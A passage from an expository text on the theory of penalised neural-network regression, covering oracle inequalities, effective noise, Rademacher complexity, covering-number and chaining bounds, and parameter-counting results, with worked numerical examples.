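If $\lambda\ge z$, the change is never negative, and the fit is zero at every input. If $\lambda<z$, some orientation has an average product with the noise above $\lambda$, if necessary after flipping the sign of its last matrix. A small positive $\kappa$ then lowers the criterion, so the estimator fits some of the noise and its prediction error is positive. The right-hand side of the oracle inequality is zero here, because the zero function has no prediction error and no penalty. The inequality therefore holds in this example exactly when $\lambda\ge z$.

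If $\lambda$ is too large, the proof still holds, but the bound is worse and the fit usually is too. Lederer and Vogt describe how the lasso becomes more biased towards zero as $\lambda$ grows, until every coefficient is zero. For networks, replacing $u_i$ by $y_i$ in the calculation above shows that the fit is zero once $\lambda$ reaches the largest value of $\left|\frac2n\sum_i y_ig_\Omega(x_i)\right|$ over the unit ball.

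A regression with one coefficient shows both effects. Let $\beta^*=1$, let the input have mean square 1, and suppose the average product of noise and input is $-0.05$. The effective noise is then 0.1, and the fitted coefficient is $0.95-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative.

| $\lambda$ | Fitted coefficient | Prediction error | Right-hand side of the oracle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0 (the inequality fails) |
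| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is smallest at $\lambda=0.1$, which equals the effective noise, but the smallest error in the table is at $\lambda=0$. With only one coefficient, least squares fits little of the noise, so it does well without a penalty. Lederer and colleagues likewise caution that, in linear regression generally, the $\lambda$ that gives the best bound need not minimise the prediction error. An analyst also can't calculate the effective noise, because the $u_i$ are unobserved, so choosing $\lambda$ in practice is a separate problem.

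### Why the unit ball is enough, and why any minimiser will do

Restricting the supremum to the unit ball keeps it finite, and the penalty accounts for the scale separately. Over all networks, the supremum would be infinite unless every network's outputs were exactly uncorrelated with the noise, and no finite $\lambda$ could exceed an infinite supremum. For example, if a single network has an average product of 0.01 with the noise, multiplying its last matrix by a million raises the product to 10,000.

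The fitted $\hat\Omega$ depends on the noise, so the bound must hold over the whole ball, rather than for one orientation, to be certain to cover $\hat\Omega$.

The proof uses one fact about the fitted network: its criterion is no larger than the competitor's. Every global minimiser has this property, so the bound holds for all of them. For an approximate minimiser whose criterion is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the same steps give the same bound plus $\varepsilon$. The proof gives no useful bound for a local minimum with a much higher criterion, even if the surface around it is flat.

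### Effective noise and Rademacher complexity

The effective noise resembles two standard measures of the size of a function class. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of both. For fixed inputs and the unit ball, the Rademacher complexity is

$$R=\mathbb{E}\sup_{h(\Omega)\le1}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,g_\Omega(x_i)\right| ,$$

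where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Gaussian complexity replaces these signs by standard normal variables, up to a convention about the factor in front.

Lederer stresses that the signs in Rademacher complexity are artificial, because the analyst adds them to measure how well the class can match random labels. The effective noise contains the actual errors in the responses and measures how much they can influence the fit. His definition of Rademacher complexity also averages over random inputs, whereas the effective noise takes the inputs as given. Rademacher complexity is an expectation, but the effective noise is a random variable, so the theorem needs a quantile.

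Rademacher complexity and the effective noise also enter proofs differently. A typical risk bound based on Rademacher complexity shows that the average loss on the data is close to the expected loss simultaneously for every function in the class. The proof usually relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires that changing one observation changes the average only slightly, so the loss must be bounded. The squared loss is unbounded when the noise is unbounded. The proof above avoids this problem because it compares two networks on the same data, so the terms $u_i^2$ cancel. Part of this advantage comes from the easier goal of bounding the prediction error only at the observed inputs. When Lederer extends his bound to new inputs, random signs return in the proof, although he treats them as another kind of sub-Gaussian noise.

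His conclusion that there are no general techniques for relating effective noise to Rademacher complexity is too strong. Taheri and colleagues point out that for independent standard normal noise, the expected effective noise is the Gaussian complexity of the unit ball. If the noise consists of random signs, the expected effective noise is exactly $2R$.

A relation also holds for any independent noise that is symmetric around zero. Such noise is a random sign times a magnitude, $u_i=\epsilon_i|u_i|$. With the magnitudes held fixed, replacing all of them by the largest cannot lower the expected supremum, a fact known as the contraction principle. Averaging over the magnitudes gives an upper bound, and a similar argument with the average magnitudes gives a lower one:

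$$2R\,\min_i\mathbb{E}|u_i| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}z \;\le\; 2R\;\mathbb{E}\max_i|u_i| .$$

For sub-Gaussian noise, the expected maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2n)}$, which is about $4.5\sigma$ at $n=10{,}000$. For normal noise and the same sample size, the expected effective noise is between about $1.6\sigma R$ and $8.9\sigma R$.

Such a comparison does not require symmetric noise if the noise is bounded. In *Learning with Square Loss*, Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) replace bounded noise with random signs in a bound on the risk, with constants that depend on the size of the noise and of the functions. Bounds on Rademacher complexity can therefore often provide bounds on the expected effective noise, up to constants or a logarithmic factor. The theorem differs mainly in that it uses the effective noise without requiring a bounded loss or a predetermined limit on the scale.

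### Why the argument gives a slow rate

The effective noise cannot shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. If a fixed network in the unit ball has outputs of root-mean-square size $r$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then twice the average product of the outputs and the noise is typically of size $2\sigma r/\sqrt n$. The effective noise is the supremum of this quantity over the unit ball, so it is at least as large. For a fixed $\kappa_*$, the bound $2\lambda\kappa_*$ therefore falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the slow rate.

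The actual error can fall faster than the bound. In the single-coefficient example with $\lambda=0.1$, the error is $\lambda^2=0.01$, while the oracle inequality gives a bound of 0.19, close to $2\lambda$. With one coefficient, the error never exceeds $\lambda^2$ when $\lambda\ge z$, so if $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the error shrinks like $1/n$.

The proof loses this because it does not use the curvature of the squared loss. It expands the squares but bounds the noise term by $\hat\kappa z$ however close the fitted network is to its competitor. Their noise terms nearly cancel when the two are close, and the squared distance between them can outweigh the noise when they are far apart. Liang and colleagues use the second effect by subtracting a multiple of $g(x_i)^2$ from each noise product before taking the supremum. For a linear class with $p$ coefficients, the resulting quantity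 is of order $p/n$ under mild conditions.

Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, start from the same basic inequality but keep the noise paired with the difference between the fitted network and its competitor. They control the noise only over differences of size at most $\delta$. In a linear class of dimension $D$, the largest noise average over such differences is of order $\delta\sqrt{D/n}$, and setting this equal to $\delta^2$ gives a squared error of order $D/n$. Their bound for networks has a similar form, with a measure of the class's complexity in place of $D$ and a factor of 2 on the approximation error. They fit each network to the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point, so $k$ replaces $n$. They also assume normal noise and limit the number of nonzero weights, the size of each weight and the size of the outputs in advance.

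Lederer and colleagues call slow-rate results penalty bounds, because they depend on the penalty of the competitor and hold for any inputs. They call fast-rate results, such as the lasso's faster bound, sparsity bounds, because they depend on the number of nonzero coefficients. By these definitions, the theorem of Taheri and colleagues is a penalty bound, although they describe it as the analogue of a sparsity bound.

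## Bounding the effective noise

The oracle inequality holds once $\lambda$ exceeds the effective noise with high probability, so we need to know how large the effective noise can get. For the lasso, this meant bounding the largest of $d$ averages. For networks, the effective noise $z$ is a supremum over the infinitely many networks in a unit ball, here that of the entry-sum norm. The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for the largest of $N$ variables is therefore of no use, because $N$ is infinite.

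Taheri and colleagues address this by approximating the whole unit ball with a finite set of representative networks. This works because networks with similar weights have similar outputs, and therefore similar noise averages. They then have to work out how much the outputs change when the weights change, and how many representatives are needed.

This section uses three measures of size. The operator norm $\|W\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches a vector. The Frobenius distance $\|\Theta-\Gamma\|_F$ between two weight settings is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all weights. The prediction distance $\|g-h\|_n$ between two functions is the root-mean-square difference of their values at the observed inputs. A matrix's operator norm is at most its Frobenius norm, which is at most its entry-sum norm.

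### Swapping one layer at a time

Let $\Theta$ have matrices $W^0,\dots,W^L$ and $\Gamma$ have matrices $V^0,\dots,V^L$. To compare their outputs, we replace the matrices of $\Theta$ by those of $\Gamma$ one at a time, beginning at the input.

The small two-layer network from earlier outputs 5 at the input $(2,1)$. Suppose $\Gamma$ differs in two weights: the second hidden unit's weight on the second input is $-1$ instead of $-2$, and its outgoing weight is $-0.5$ instead of $-1$. Swapping the first matrix changes the hidden values from 7 and 2 to 7 and 3, which lowers the output to 4. Then swapping the last matrix as well raises the output to 5.5. The total change of $0.5$ is the sum of the two single changes, $-1$ and $+1.5$.

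To bound each change in general, assume that every activation function maps zero to zero and is Lipschitz with constant $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}$, which means that it never moves two points apart by more than that factor. For ReLU, $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}=1$. When we swap matrix $l$, three things happen:

1. The layers below already have the matrices of $\Gamma$, so the signal that reaches matrix $l$ has length at most $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}^{\,l}\,\|x\|\prod_{j<l}\|V^j\|$.
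2. The swap changes the result of the multiplication by at most $\|W^l-V^l\|$ times that length.
3. The layers above still have the matrices of $\Theta$, and they enlarge the change by a factor of at most $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}^{\,L-l}\prod_{j>l}\|W^j\|$.

Multiplying these factors and adding up the swaps gives

$$|g_\Theta(x)-g_\Gamma(x)| \le a_{\mathrm{Lip}}^{\,L}\,\|x\|\sum_{l=0}^L \|W^l-V^l\|\prod_{j<l}\|V^j\|\prod_{j>l}\|W^j\| .$$

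In the example, the right-hand side is about 7.2, while the output changes by only 0.5. The bound does not account for changes that cancel, or for how few signals are stretched by the maximum in every layer.

Now let both weight settings lie in the unit ball. Each term contains the norms of $L$ matrices, some from $\Theta$ and some from $\Gamma$. Each setting has total norm at most 1, so these $L$ norms add up to at most 2. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their product is at most $(2/L)^L$. The $L+1$ differences $\|W^l-V^l\|$ add up to at most $\sqrt{L+1}\,\|\Theta-\Gamma\|_F$, and Taheri and colleagues round $\sqrt{L+1}$ up to $2\sqrt L$. Averaging the squares over the inputs then gives

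$$\|g_\Theta-g_\Gamma\|_n\le c\,\|\Theta-\Gamma\|_F, \qquad c = 2\left(\frac{2a_{\mathrm{Lip}}}{L}\right)^{L}\sqrt L\;\|x\|_n ,$$

where $\|x\|_n$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. Comparing a network with the zero network also shows that $\|g_\Omega\|_n\le c$ for every $\Omega$ in the ball.

We can avoid the 2 inside the bracket. The unit ball is convex, so the straight line from $\Theta$ to $\Gamma$ stays inside it. If we move along this line in many small steps, the two ends of each step nearly coincide, and the $L$ norms add up to at most slightly more than 1. The product is then at most about $(1/L)^L$, which lowers $c$ by a factor of at least $2^L$, or 1,024 in the running example.

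### From weights to networks

The covering number of a set at radius $r$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover it, and the entropy $H(r)$ is its logarithm. Suppose we cover the weights in the unit ball by Frobenius balls of radius $r/c$. Every $\Omega$ in the unit ball then lies within $r/c$ of some centre, so by the Lipschitz bound its network lies within $r$ of that centre's network. The centres' networks therefore cover the set of networks at radius $r$, with no more balls than we used for the weights.

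This step removes the network from the problem and leaves a question about the $\ell_1$ ball in $P$ dimensions, which is the set of all lists of $P$ numbers whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

### Covering the ball by random sampling

A random-sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey covers the ball with much lower entropy than a grid, whose entropy is proportional to $P$. Taheri and colleagues take their version of the argument from Lederer's *Bounds for Rademacher Processes via Chaining* (2010), and *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* (2018) has a particularly short version.

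We can treat a point of the ball as a probability distribution. For example, the point $(0.5, -0.3)$ in two dimensions is the mean of a random vector that equals $(1,0)$ with probability 0.5, $(0,-1)$ with probability 0.3, and the zero vector with probability 0.2. The average of many independent draws of this vector will therefore be close to the point. An average of $k$ draws also takes only finitely many values.

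In $P$ dimensions, let $v$ be any point of the ball. Draw the $j$-th unit vector, with the sign of $v_j$, with probability $|v_j|$, and the zero vector otherwise. Each draw has length at most 1 and expectation $v$. The average $\bar U$ of $k$ independent draws therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar U-v\|_2^2\le\frac1k .$$

At least one possible value of the average $\bar U$ must lie within $1/\sqrt k$ of $v$.

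Each draw has at most $2P+1$ possible values: $P$ unit vectors with two signs each, and zero. There are thus at most $(2P+1)^k$ averages, whatever $v$ was. For radius $\varepsilon$ we need $k=\lceil1/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ draws, and the entropy of the ball is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\log(2P+1) .$$

The number of weights affects only the number of options for each draw. Taking the logarithm of the count $(2P+1)^k$ gives $k\log(2P+1)$, which is where $\log P$ comes from. The random draws are used only to prove that a good average exists, and fitting a network does not require them.

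For the running example and $\varepsilon=0.1$, we need 100 draws, and the entropy is at most about 1,092. The usual volume argument for the Euclidean unit ball, which contains the $\ell_1$ ball, gives $P\log(1+2/\varepsilon)$, or about 84,000. Lederer's 2010 report improves the count a little further by ignoring the order of the draws, which lowers 1,092 to about 731. After several simplifications, Taheri and colleagues arrive at

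$$H(r)\le\frac{6c^2}{r^2}\log\left(\max\left\{\frac{ePr^2}{c^2},\,2e\right\}\right)$$

for the networks, which is about 4,000 at the same relative radius. The dependence on $P$ and $r$ is what matters for the rate, and the constants are loose.

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor in the sampling bound becomes large at small radii, and below roughly $1/\sqrt P$ the volume argument gives a tighter bound. *Sharp oracle inequalities for the prediction of a high-dimensional matrix* (2010) therefore uses sampling for large radii and volume for small ones. The calculation below uses no radii much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, so the volume argument does not improve it when there are more weights than observations.

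### Adding up the scales

We could now pick one radius and finish. Replace every network by its nearest centre, bound the maximum over the centres, and add what the replacement can cost. The cost follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: moving a network by a prediction distance of $r$ changes its noise average by at most $2r$ times the root-mean-square noise. A small radius keeps this cost low but requires many centres. At the best compromise, the bound is about

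$$4\sigma c\left(\frac{2\log(2P+1)}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

which falls only like $n^{-1/4}$.

Chaining recovers the rate $n^{-1/2}$ by using several covers at once, with radii $c/2, c/4, \dots, c/2^S$. It connects the zero network to any given network through a chain of centres, one from each cover. The noise average of the given network is the sum of the changes in the noise average along the chain, plus the change from the last centre to the network itself.

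Consider the link between the covers at radii $c/2^{s-1}$ and $c/2^s$. Its two ends are both close to the same network, so they are at most $3c/2^s$ apart, and the change in the noise average is sub-Gaussian with typical size $6\sigma c/(2^s\sqrt n)$. There are at most $e^{2H(c/2^s)}$ such links. By the bound for maxima, the largest change is on average at most

$$\frac{12\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{c}{2^s}\sqrt{H(c/2^s)} .$$

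By the sampling argument, $H(c/2^s)\le4^s\log(2P+1)$. The factor $2^s$ from the square root of the entropy cancels the $2^s$ in the denominator, so every scale contributes the same amount. Adding $S$ scales and the cost of the final step gives

$$\mathbb{E}z\le\frac{12\,\sigma c\,S\sqrt{\log(2P+1)}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{2\sigma c}{2^S} .$$

With $S$ about $\tfrac12\log_2n$, the last term is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the whole bound is of order $\sigma c\sqrt{\log P}\,\log n/\sqrt n$, where the factor $\log n$ comes from the number of scales.

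Textbooks usually write the sum over scales as an integral, named after Richard Dudley:

$$\mathbb{E}z\le\frac{24\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}\int_{r_0/2}^{c/2}\sqrt{H(r)}\,dr+2\sigma r_0 ,$$

where $r_0$ is the smallest radius. Here $\sqrt{H(r)}$ is proportional to $1/r$, whose integral is a logarithm. Without the lower limit the integral would be infinite, so Taheri and colleagues cut it off at a positive radius.

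Chaining has the better rate, but its constants can make its bound looser than the single cover's at moderate sample sizes. In the running example with $n=10{,}000$, the single cover gives $\mathbb{E}z\le0.86\,\sigma c$. Chaining gives $1.29\,\sigma c$ with two scales, the best choice, and $2.8\,\sigma c$ with seven scales, which is $\tfrac12\log_2n$ rounded up. Cauchy–Schwarz alone gives $2\sigma c$. With these constants, chaining gives a smaller bound than the single cover only above about 700,000 observations.

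The oracle inequality needs a bound on the effective noise that holds with high probability rather than only on average. Taheri and colleagues use an inequality from Sara van de Geer's book on empirical processes. The inequality combines chaining with a tail estimate. The final step of the chain depends on the size of the noise, so the inequality covers the case where the mean squared noise stays below a fixed level. A separate inequality shows that the probability of exceeding this level falls exponentially in $n$. For $n$ large enough, the two failure probabilities add up to at most $1/n$.

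### The threshold for the tuning parameter

This gives the threshold already quoted for ReLU, now with a general Lipschitz constant. For $n$ large enough, the oracle inequality holds with probability at least $1-1/n$ if

$$\lambda \ge a\left(\frac{2a_{\mathrm{Lip}}}{L}\right)^{L}\|x\|_n\,\sqrt{L\log(2P)}\;\frac{\log(2n)}{\sqrt n} .$$

| Factor | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | A constant that depends only on the noise | Deviation inequality and rounding |
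| $(2a_{\mathrm{Lip}}/L)^L$ | $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the activations' Lipschitz constant, $L$ the depth | Product of $L$ matrix norms in each swap |
| $\lVert x\rVert_n$ | Root-mean-square Euclidean length of the inputs | Length of the signal entering the network |
| $\sqrt L$ | | Adding the swaps of $L+1$ matrices |
| $\sqrt{\log(2P)}$ | $P$ is the number of weights | Options for each draw in the sampling argument |
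| $\log(2n)$ | $n$ is the sample size | Number of scales in Dudley's integral |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | | Averaging $n$ independent noise variables |

The lasso threshold has no factor $\log(2n)$, a difference that Lederer explains in a 2010 report. A linear function on the $\ell_1$ ball attains its maximum at a corner, where one coefficient is $1$ or $-1$ and the others are zero, so it is enough to compare the corners. This is not enough for a network with hidden layers, because its output is not linear in its weights and is zero when only one weight is nonzero. For functions that are nonlinear but Lipschitz in their parameters, the report's bound keeps a factor $\log(n+1)$.

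A finer form of chaining removes it. *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (2025) describes Michel Talagrand's generic chaining, which determines the expected supremum of a Gaussian process, up to constants, from the distances between its points alone. The upper half of this result also applies to sub-Gaussian noise. By the Lipschitz bound, the distances between our noise averages are at most $2\sigma c/\sqrt n$ times the Frobenius distances between the weights. The Gaussian process with exactly these Frobenius distances is $\sum_j\omega_jG_j$, where the $G_j$ are independent standard normal variables. It is linear, so its supremum over the ball is $\max_j|G_j|$, which is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log(2P)}$. Hence

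$$\mathbb{E}z\le C\,\sigma c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2P)}{n}}$$

for a universal constant $C$. The factor $\log(2n)$, which is about 10 at $n=10{,}000$, is therefore a product of the proof technique. Whether dropping it lowers the bound at a given sample size depends on $C$, for which the general theory gives no convenient value.

### A version with the largest input coordinate

For the estimator that penalises only the last layer, Lederer's 2022 paper gives a different threshold. With a single output and the squared error divided by $n$, it is

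$$\lambda\ge a'\,\|x\|_{n,\infty}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\big(\log(2nP)\big)^3}{n}},\qquad \|x\|_{n,\infty}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_j x_{ij}^2} ,$$

where $a'$ again depends only on the noise. The activations here have Lipschitz constant 1. The cubed logarithm contains the same two ingredients as before: one power comes from the entropy and two come from squaring the logarithm in Dudley's integral. Putting $n$ and $P$ into a single logarithm makes the formula shorter but larger. In the running example with $n=10{,}000$, the logarithmic factors amount to about 90, compared with 33 in the threshold of Taheri and colleagues.

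The factor $(2/L)^L$ is absent because each inner layer may have norm up to 1, so the product of the norms can be as large as 1. Lederer points out that limiting the sum of the layers' norms instead would restore the factor.

The other change is in how the size of the inputs is measured. Taheri and colleagues use the Euclidean length of each input, while Lederer uses its largest coordinate, which can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. He compares the two on the training data of MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. Each image has $28\times28$ pixels, so the factor can be at most 28. It is about 9 for MNIST and about 12 for Fashion-MNIST. Since the threshold falls like $1/\sqrt n$, a ninefold reduction has about the same effect as 81 times as much data. Some earlier bounds use the largest coordinate over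 all images instead of an average over images, but this makes almost no difference on these two data sets.

The proof of this threshold has two gaps. The first is that the Lipschitz bound, which combines the largest input coordinate with the Frobenius distance between the weights, is false. For example, if a single hidden unit has 100 inputs that all equal 1, changing every weight from 0 to $1/100$ changes its output by 1, but the bound allows a change of only 0.1. We can repair this by measuring the sampling error in the outputs instead of the weights, because each draw keeps a single weight, and with a single weight of size 1 the output is at most the largest input coordinate.

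The second gap concerns depth. The $L$ inner layers can each have norm 1, so their total norm can be $L$, whereas the stated entropy is that of a ball with total norm 1. To approximate the network to accuracy $r$, we can approximate each layer to accuracy $r/L$, which takes on the order of $L^2/r^2$ draws per layer and $L^3/r^2$ in total. These steps give a factor of $L^{3/2}$ instead of $\sqrt L$. *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* also gets $L^{3/2}$ in the corresponding calculation.

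The factor $\sqrt L$ is still credible. Lederer notes that it agrees with a result of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, who bounded the Rademacher complexity of such networks by a different technique. For noise that is symmetric around zero, the comparison between Rademacher complexity and effective noise turns their result into a bound on the effective noise with the same dependence on depth and an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

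### Group norms, other activations and heavy-tailed noise

The argument is modular, so a change in the norm, the activation or the noise affects only some of the steps.

The group norm, which tends to switch off whole units, requires a different covering step. A unit with 50 outgoing weights of size $1/\sqrt{50}$ has group norm 1, but its entry-sum norm is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. In general, a layer with group norm 1 can have an entry-sum norm as large as the square root of the width. Lederer therefore covers a larger $\ell_1$ ball, which introduces the square root of the width into his bound for node sparsity. He also uses the Euclidean length of the inputs again. For data sets the size of MNIST, he concludes that the width should be considerably smaller than 60,000 if node sparsity is the only form of regularisation.

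The swapping step needs each activation to be Lipschitz and to satisfy $f(0)=0$. Taheri and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU and tanh, all with $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}=1$, and Swish, with $a_{\mathrm{Lip}}=1.1$. Over ten hidden layers, Swish increases the threshold by a factor of about 2.6. The sigmoid fails the second condition because its value at zero is $1/2$, so a layer can produce a long signal from a short one. *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* uses the fact that sigmoid outputs never exceed 1. A layer of $w$ sigmoid units then produces a signal of length at most $\sqrt w$, and the bound may grow with the square root of the width. The swapping argument fails altogether for an activation that jumps, such as a step function, because an arbitrarily small change in a weight can flip a unit's output.

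Heavy-tailed noise affects the chaining step, which needs a tail estimate for the difference between two points. *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* stresses that this estimate is false for heavy-tailed averages. If the noise is symmetric and has finite variance, we can still bound the expected effective noise by splitting each $u_i$ into a random sign and a magnitude, as in the comparison with Rademacher complexity. Random signs are sub-Gaussian, so the earlier steps apply with each input weighted by $|u_i|$. Averaging over the magnitudes then gives a bound of the same order as before, with the standard deviation of the noise in place of $\sigma$.

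The price appears in the probability. Lederer and van de Geer (2011), in *New concentration inequalities for suprema of empirical processes*, assume only that the envelope, a variable at least as large as every term in the supremum, has a finite $p$-th moment of at most $M^p$. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}\max\{z-2\,\mathbb{E}z,\,0\}\le\frac{72M}{n^{1-1/p}}+\frac{4s}{\sqrt n} ,$$

where $s$ is the largest root-mean-square size of the terms for any single network. The envelope can be much larger than the terms for a single network, but for $p>2$ its contribution falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

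However, the effective noise is more likely to deviate far from its expectation than under sub-Gaussian noise. If the envelope has eight finite moments and the failure probability must be $1/n$, the inequality requires an extra term, beyond the expected effective noise, that falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. With a fixed failure probability, such as 5 per cent, the rate remains $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms.

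## Counting the parameters

Taheri and colleagues derive a threshold for $\lambda$ that depends on the number of weights, $P$, only through the factor $\sqrt{\log(2P)}$. The dependence is this mild because of the entry-sum constraint on the weights. Without any constraint, the corresponding factor is roughly $P$. Other constraints lead to a factor of the square root of the width, or to no dependence on the width.

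The table below compares four cases and leaves out constants, depth, norms and further logarithms. Peeling, in the last row, is a proof method that removes one layer at a time. The last column shows the effect of giving the running example a million times as many weights while keeping its 100 inputs and 10 hidden layers. Each hidden layer then has about 55,000 units.

| Limit on the weights | Dependence on size and data | Effect of a millionfold increase in $P$ |
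|---|---|---|
| None | $P/n$ | × 1,000,000 |
| Group norm of each layer | $\sqrt{\text{width}/n}$ | × 33 |
| Entry-sum norm | $\sqrt{\log(2P)/n}$ | × 1.5 |
| Norm product, with a peeling proof | $1/\sqrt n$ | × 1 |

### Networks with unlimited weights

The usual measure of size for an unconstrained class of functions is its pseudo-dimension. This is the largest $m$ for which we can choose $m$ inputs, and a threshold for each, so that functions in the class produce all $2^m$ patterns of values above or below the thresholds. Linear functions of $d$ coordinates have pseudo-dimension $d$. The VC-dimension has the same definition, but with every threshold equal to zero. For networks, the bounds below apply to both dimensions.

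Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest pseudo-dimension $D$ of a ReLU network with $P$ parameters and depth $L$ satisfies

$$c\,PL\log(P/L)\;\le\; D\;\le\; C\,PL\log P$$

for constants $c$ and $C$. They include the output in the number of layers, which changes only the constants. Unless the depth is almost as large as the number of parameters, the two sides are of the same order. The lower bound holds for some architecture of each size, not for every architecture.

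To prove the upper bound, we fix $m$ inputs and let the weights vary. Whether a first-layer unit is active at a given input depends on the sign of a linear function of the weights. These signs divide the space of weights into regions, and within each region the first layer's outputs are polynomials in the weights. The signs in each later layer divide the regions further, up to the output. By a classical lemma, $q$ polynomials of degree at most $k$ in $N\le q$ variables have at most $2(2eqk/N)^N$ sign patterns, which limits the number of pieces each region is divided into. The polynomials at a given layer involve all the weights up to that layer, so $N$ is the number of those weights. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers adds their exponents. The network can therefore produce all $2^m$ sign patterns at the $m$ inputs only if $m$ is at most about this sum times a logarithm.

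The factor $L$ arises because the sum counts each weight once for every layer from its own to the output. In the running example the sum is $5{,}000+7{,}500+\dots+27{,}500+27{,}550=190{,}050$, or 6.9 times $P$. Bartlett and colleagues call this ratio the effective depth. It would range from close to 1 if most weights were near the output to close to 11 if most were near the input. With the constants they state, the pseudo-dimension of the running example is at most about 3.5 million, almost 130 times the number of weights.

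The lower bound uses networks that store labels in the binary digits of their weights. The first layer selects a weight, and the later layers extract its digits, so a weight with 20 digits can hold the labels of 20 inputs. Deeper networks can extract more digits from each weight. But the extraction needs very steep functions, and for $m$ digits the construction uses weights of about $2^{m+2}$, or about 4 million when $m = 20$. A norm constraint excludes such networks, so the lower bound does not contradict the much milder dependence on $P$ in that setting.

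*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* uses the pseudo-dimension to bound the error of least squares without a penalty. It assumes bounded noise and clips the network's outputs to a fixed interval, because unlimited weights would otherwise allow unlimited outputs. The fitted network's expected squared distance from $g^*$ at a new input is then at most twice the approximation error plus a term of order $D/n$, up to logarithms. For the running example with a million observations, $PL/n$ is about 0.28, but the explicit bound on the pseudo-dimension gives $D/n\approx3.5$ before the remaining constants and logarithms, so the error bound is vacuous if $g^*$ has mean square 1.

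### Where counting gives the right answer

An unpenalised network's prediction error can be as large as its parameter count implies. Zhan and Xia (2024), in *Consistency for Large Neural Networks*, consider a single input variable and responses that are pure standard normal noise, so $g^*=0$. A network with at least $n+3$ hidden ReLU units can reproduce every response, and they show that its expected prediction error is exactly 1, however large the sample size $n$.

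When the number of parameters is small compared with $n$, counting can give a sharp guarantee. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, study simple convolutional networks, which apply the same short list of weights, called a filter, to successive segments of the input. For a filter of $m$ weights whose outputs are added up, least squares has a root-mean-square error of order

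$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{m\log d}{n}}$$

at new inputs, so its squared error is about $m/n$ up to a logarithm. They also prove a minimax lower bound, meaning a limit on what any estimator can achieve for every filter of this size, and it matches up to logarithms. With 10 weights in the filter and 1,000 input coordinates, the relevant count is 10, so the network needs roughly a hundredth of the data that a linear model with 1,000 separate coefficients would need.

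The same holds for two larger models. If the network also has an unknown weight for each segment, the squared error scales with the total number of filter and segment weights, provided that the filter moves by a distance comparable to its length. For a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, the error scales with the product of the input dimension and the number of hidden units when the sequence length is at most the input dimension.

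None of these guarantees depends on the size of the weights. Du and colleagues contrast this with norm-based bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the squared error. Halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data under such a bound, but only four times as much under theirs.

Their models are much simpler than the running example. They have no nonlinear activations, and the simplest is linear regression with $m$ coefficients. The theorems assume that the data-generating function is itself a network of the given form and that the inputs vary in all directions. The theorems show that sharing weights lowers the effective parameter count, but not that a deep ReLU network needs as many observations as it has weights.

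### Entry-sum and group constraints

The bounds $P/n$ and $\sqrt{\log(2P)/n}$ differ because the entropies behind them grow at different rates as the radius $r$ shrinks. For a class of pseudo-dimension $D$, the entropy is at most of order $D\log(n/r)$, which is already large at large $r$ but grows slowly. For an entry-sum ball, it is of order $\log(P)/r^2$, which is small at large $r$ but grows quickly. More data require a smaller radius, so the advantage of the entry-sum bound fades as $n$ increases.

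The exact power of the logarithm makes little difference. In the running example, a millionfold increase in $P$ raises $\sqrt{\log(2P)}$ from 3.3 to 5.0, a factor of about 1.5. The same increase in $P$ raises Lederer's $\big(\log(2nP)\big)^{3/2}$ by a factor of about 1.9 at $n=10^6$.

For the group norm, Lederer's bound has an additional factor of $\sqrt{50}\approx7$ in the running example, but it can still be smaller than the entry-sum bound because the norms differ. If all the weights leaving a unit have the same size, each of the ten matrices that lead into a hidden layer has an entry-sum norm $\sqrt{50}$ times its group norm. The product of the entry-sum norms over the whole network is then $50^5$, or about 300 million, times the product of the group norms. The group bound also uses the Euclidean length of the inputs, which can add another factor of 10 with 100 inputs, but it is still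 far smaller for this network. If every unit has only one outgoing connection, the two norms are equal and the entry-sum bound is smaller.

### Why the width can disappear

Neyshabur and colleagues remove the width by bounding the Rademacher complexity one layer at a time. Fix the random signs $\epsilon_i$ and the outputs $h(x_i)$ of the layers below. For a hidden unit with incoming weights $w$, define

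$$G(w)=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\max\{0,\,w^\top h(x_i)\}\right| .$$

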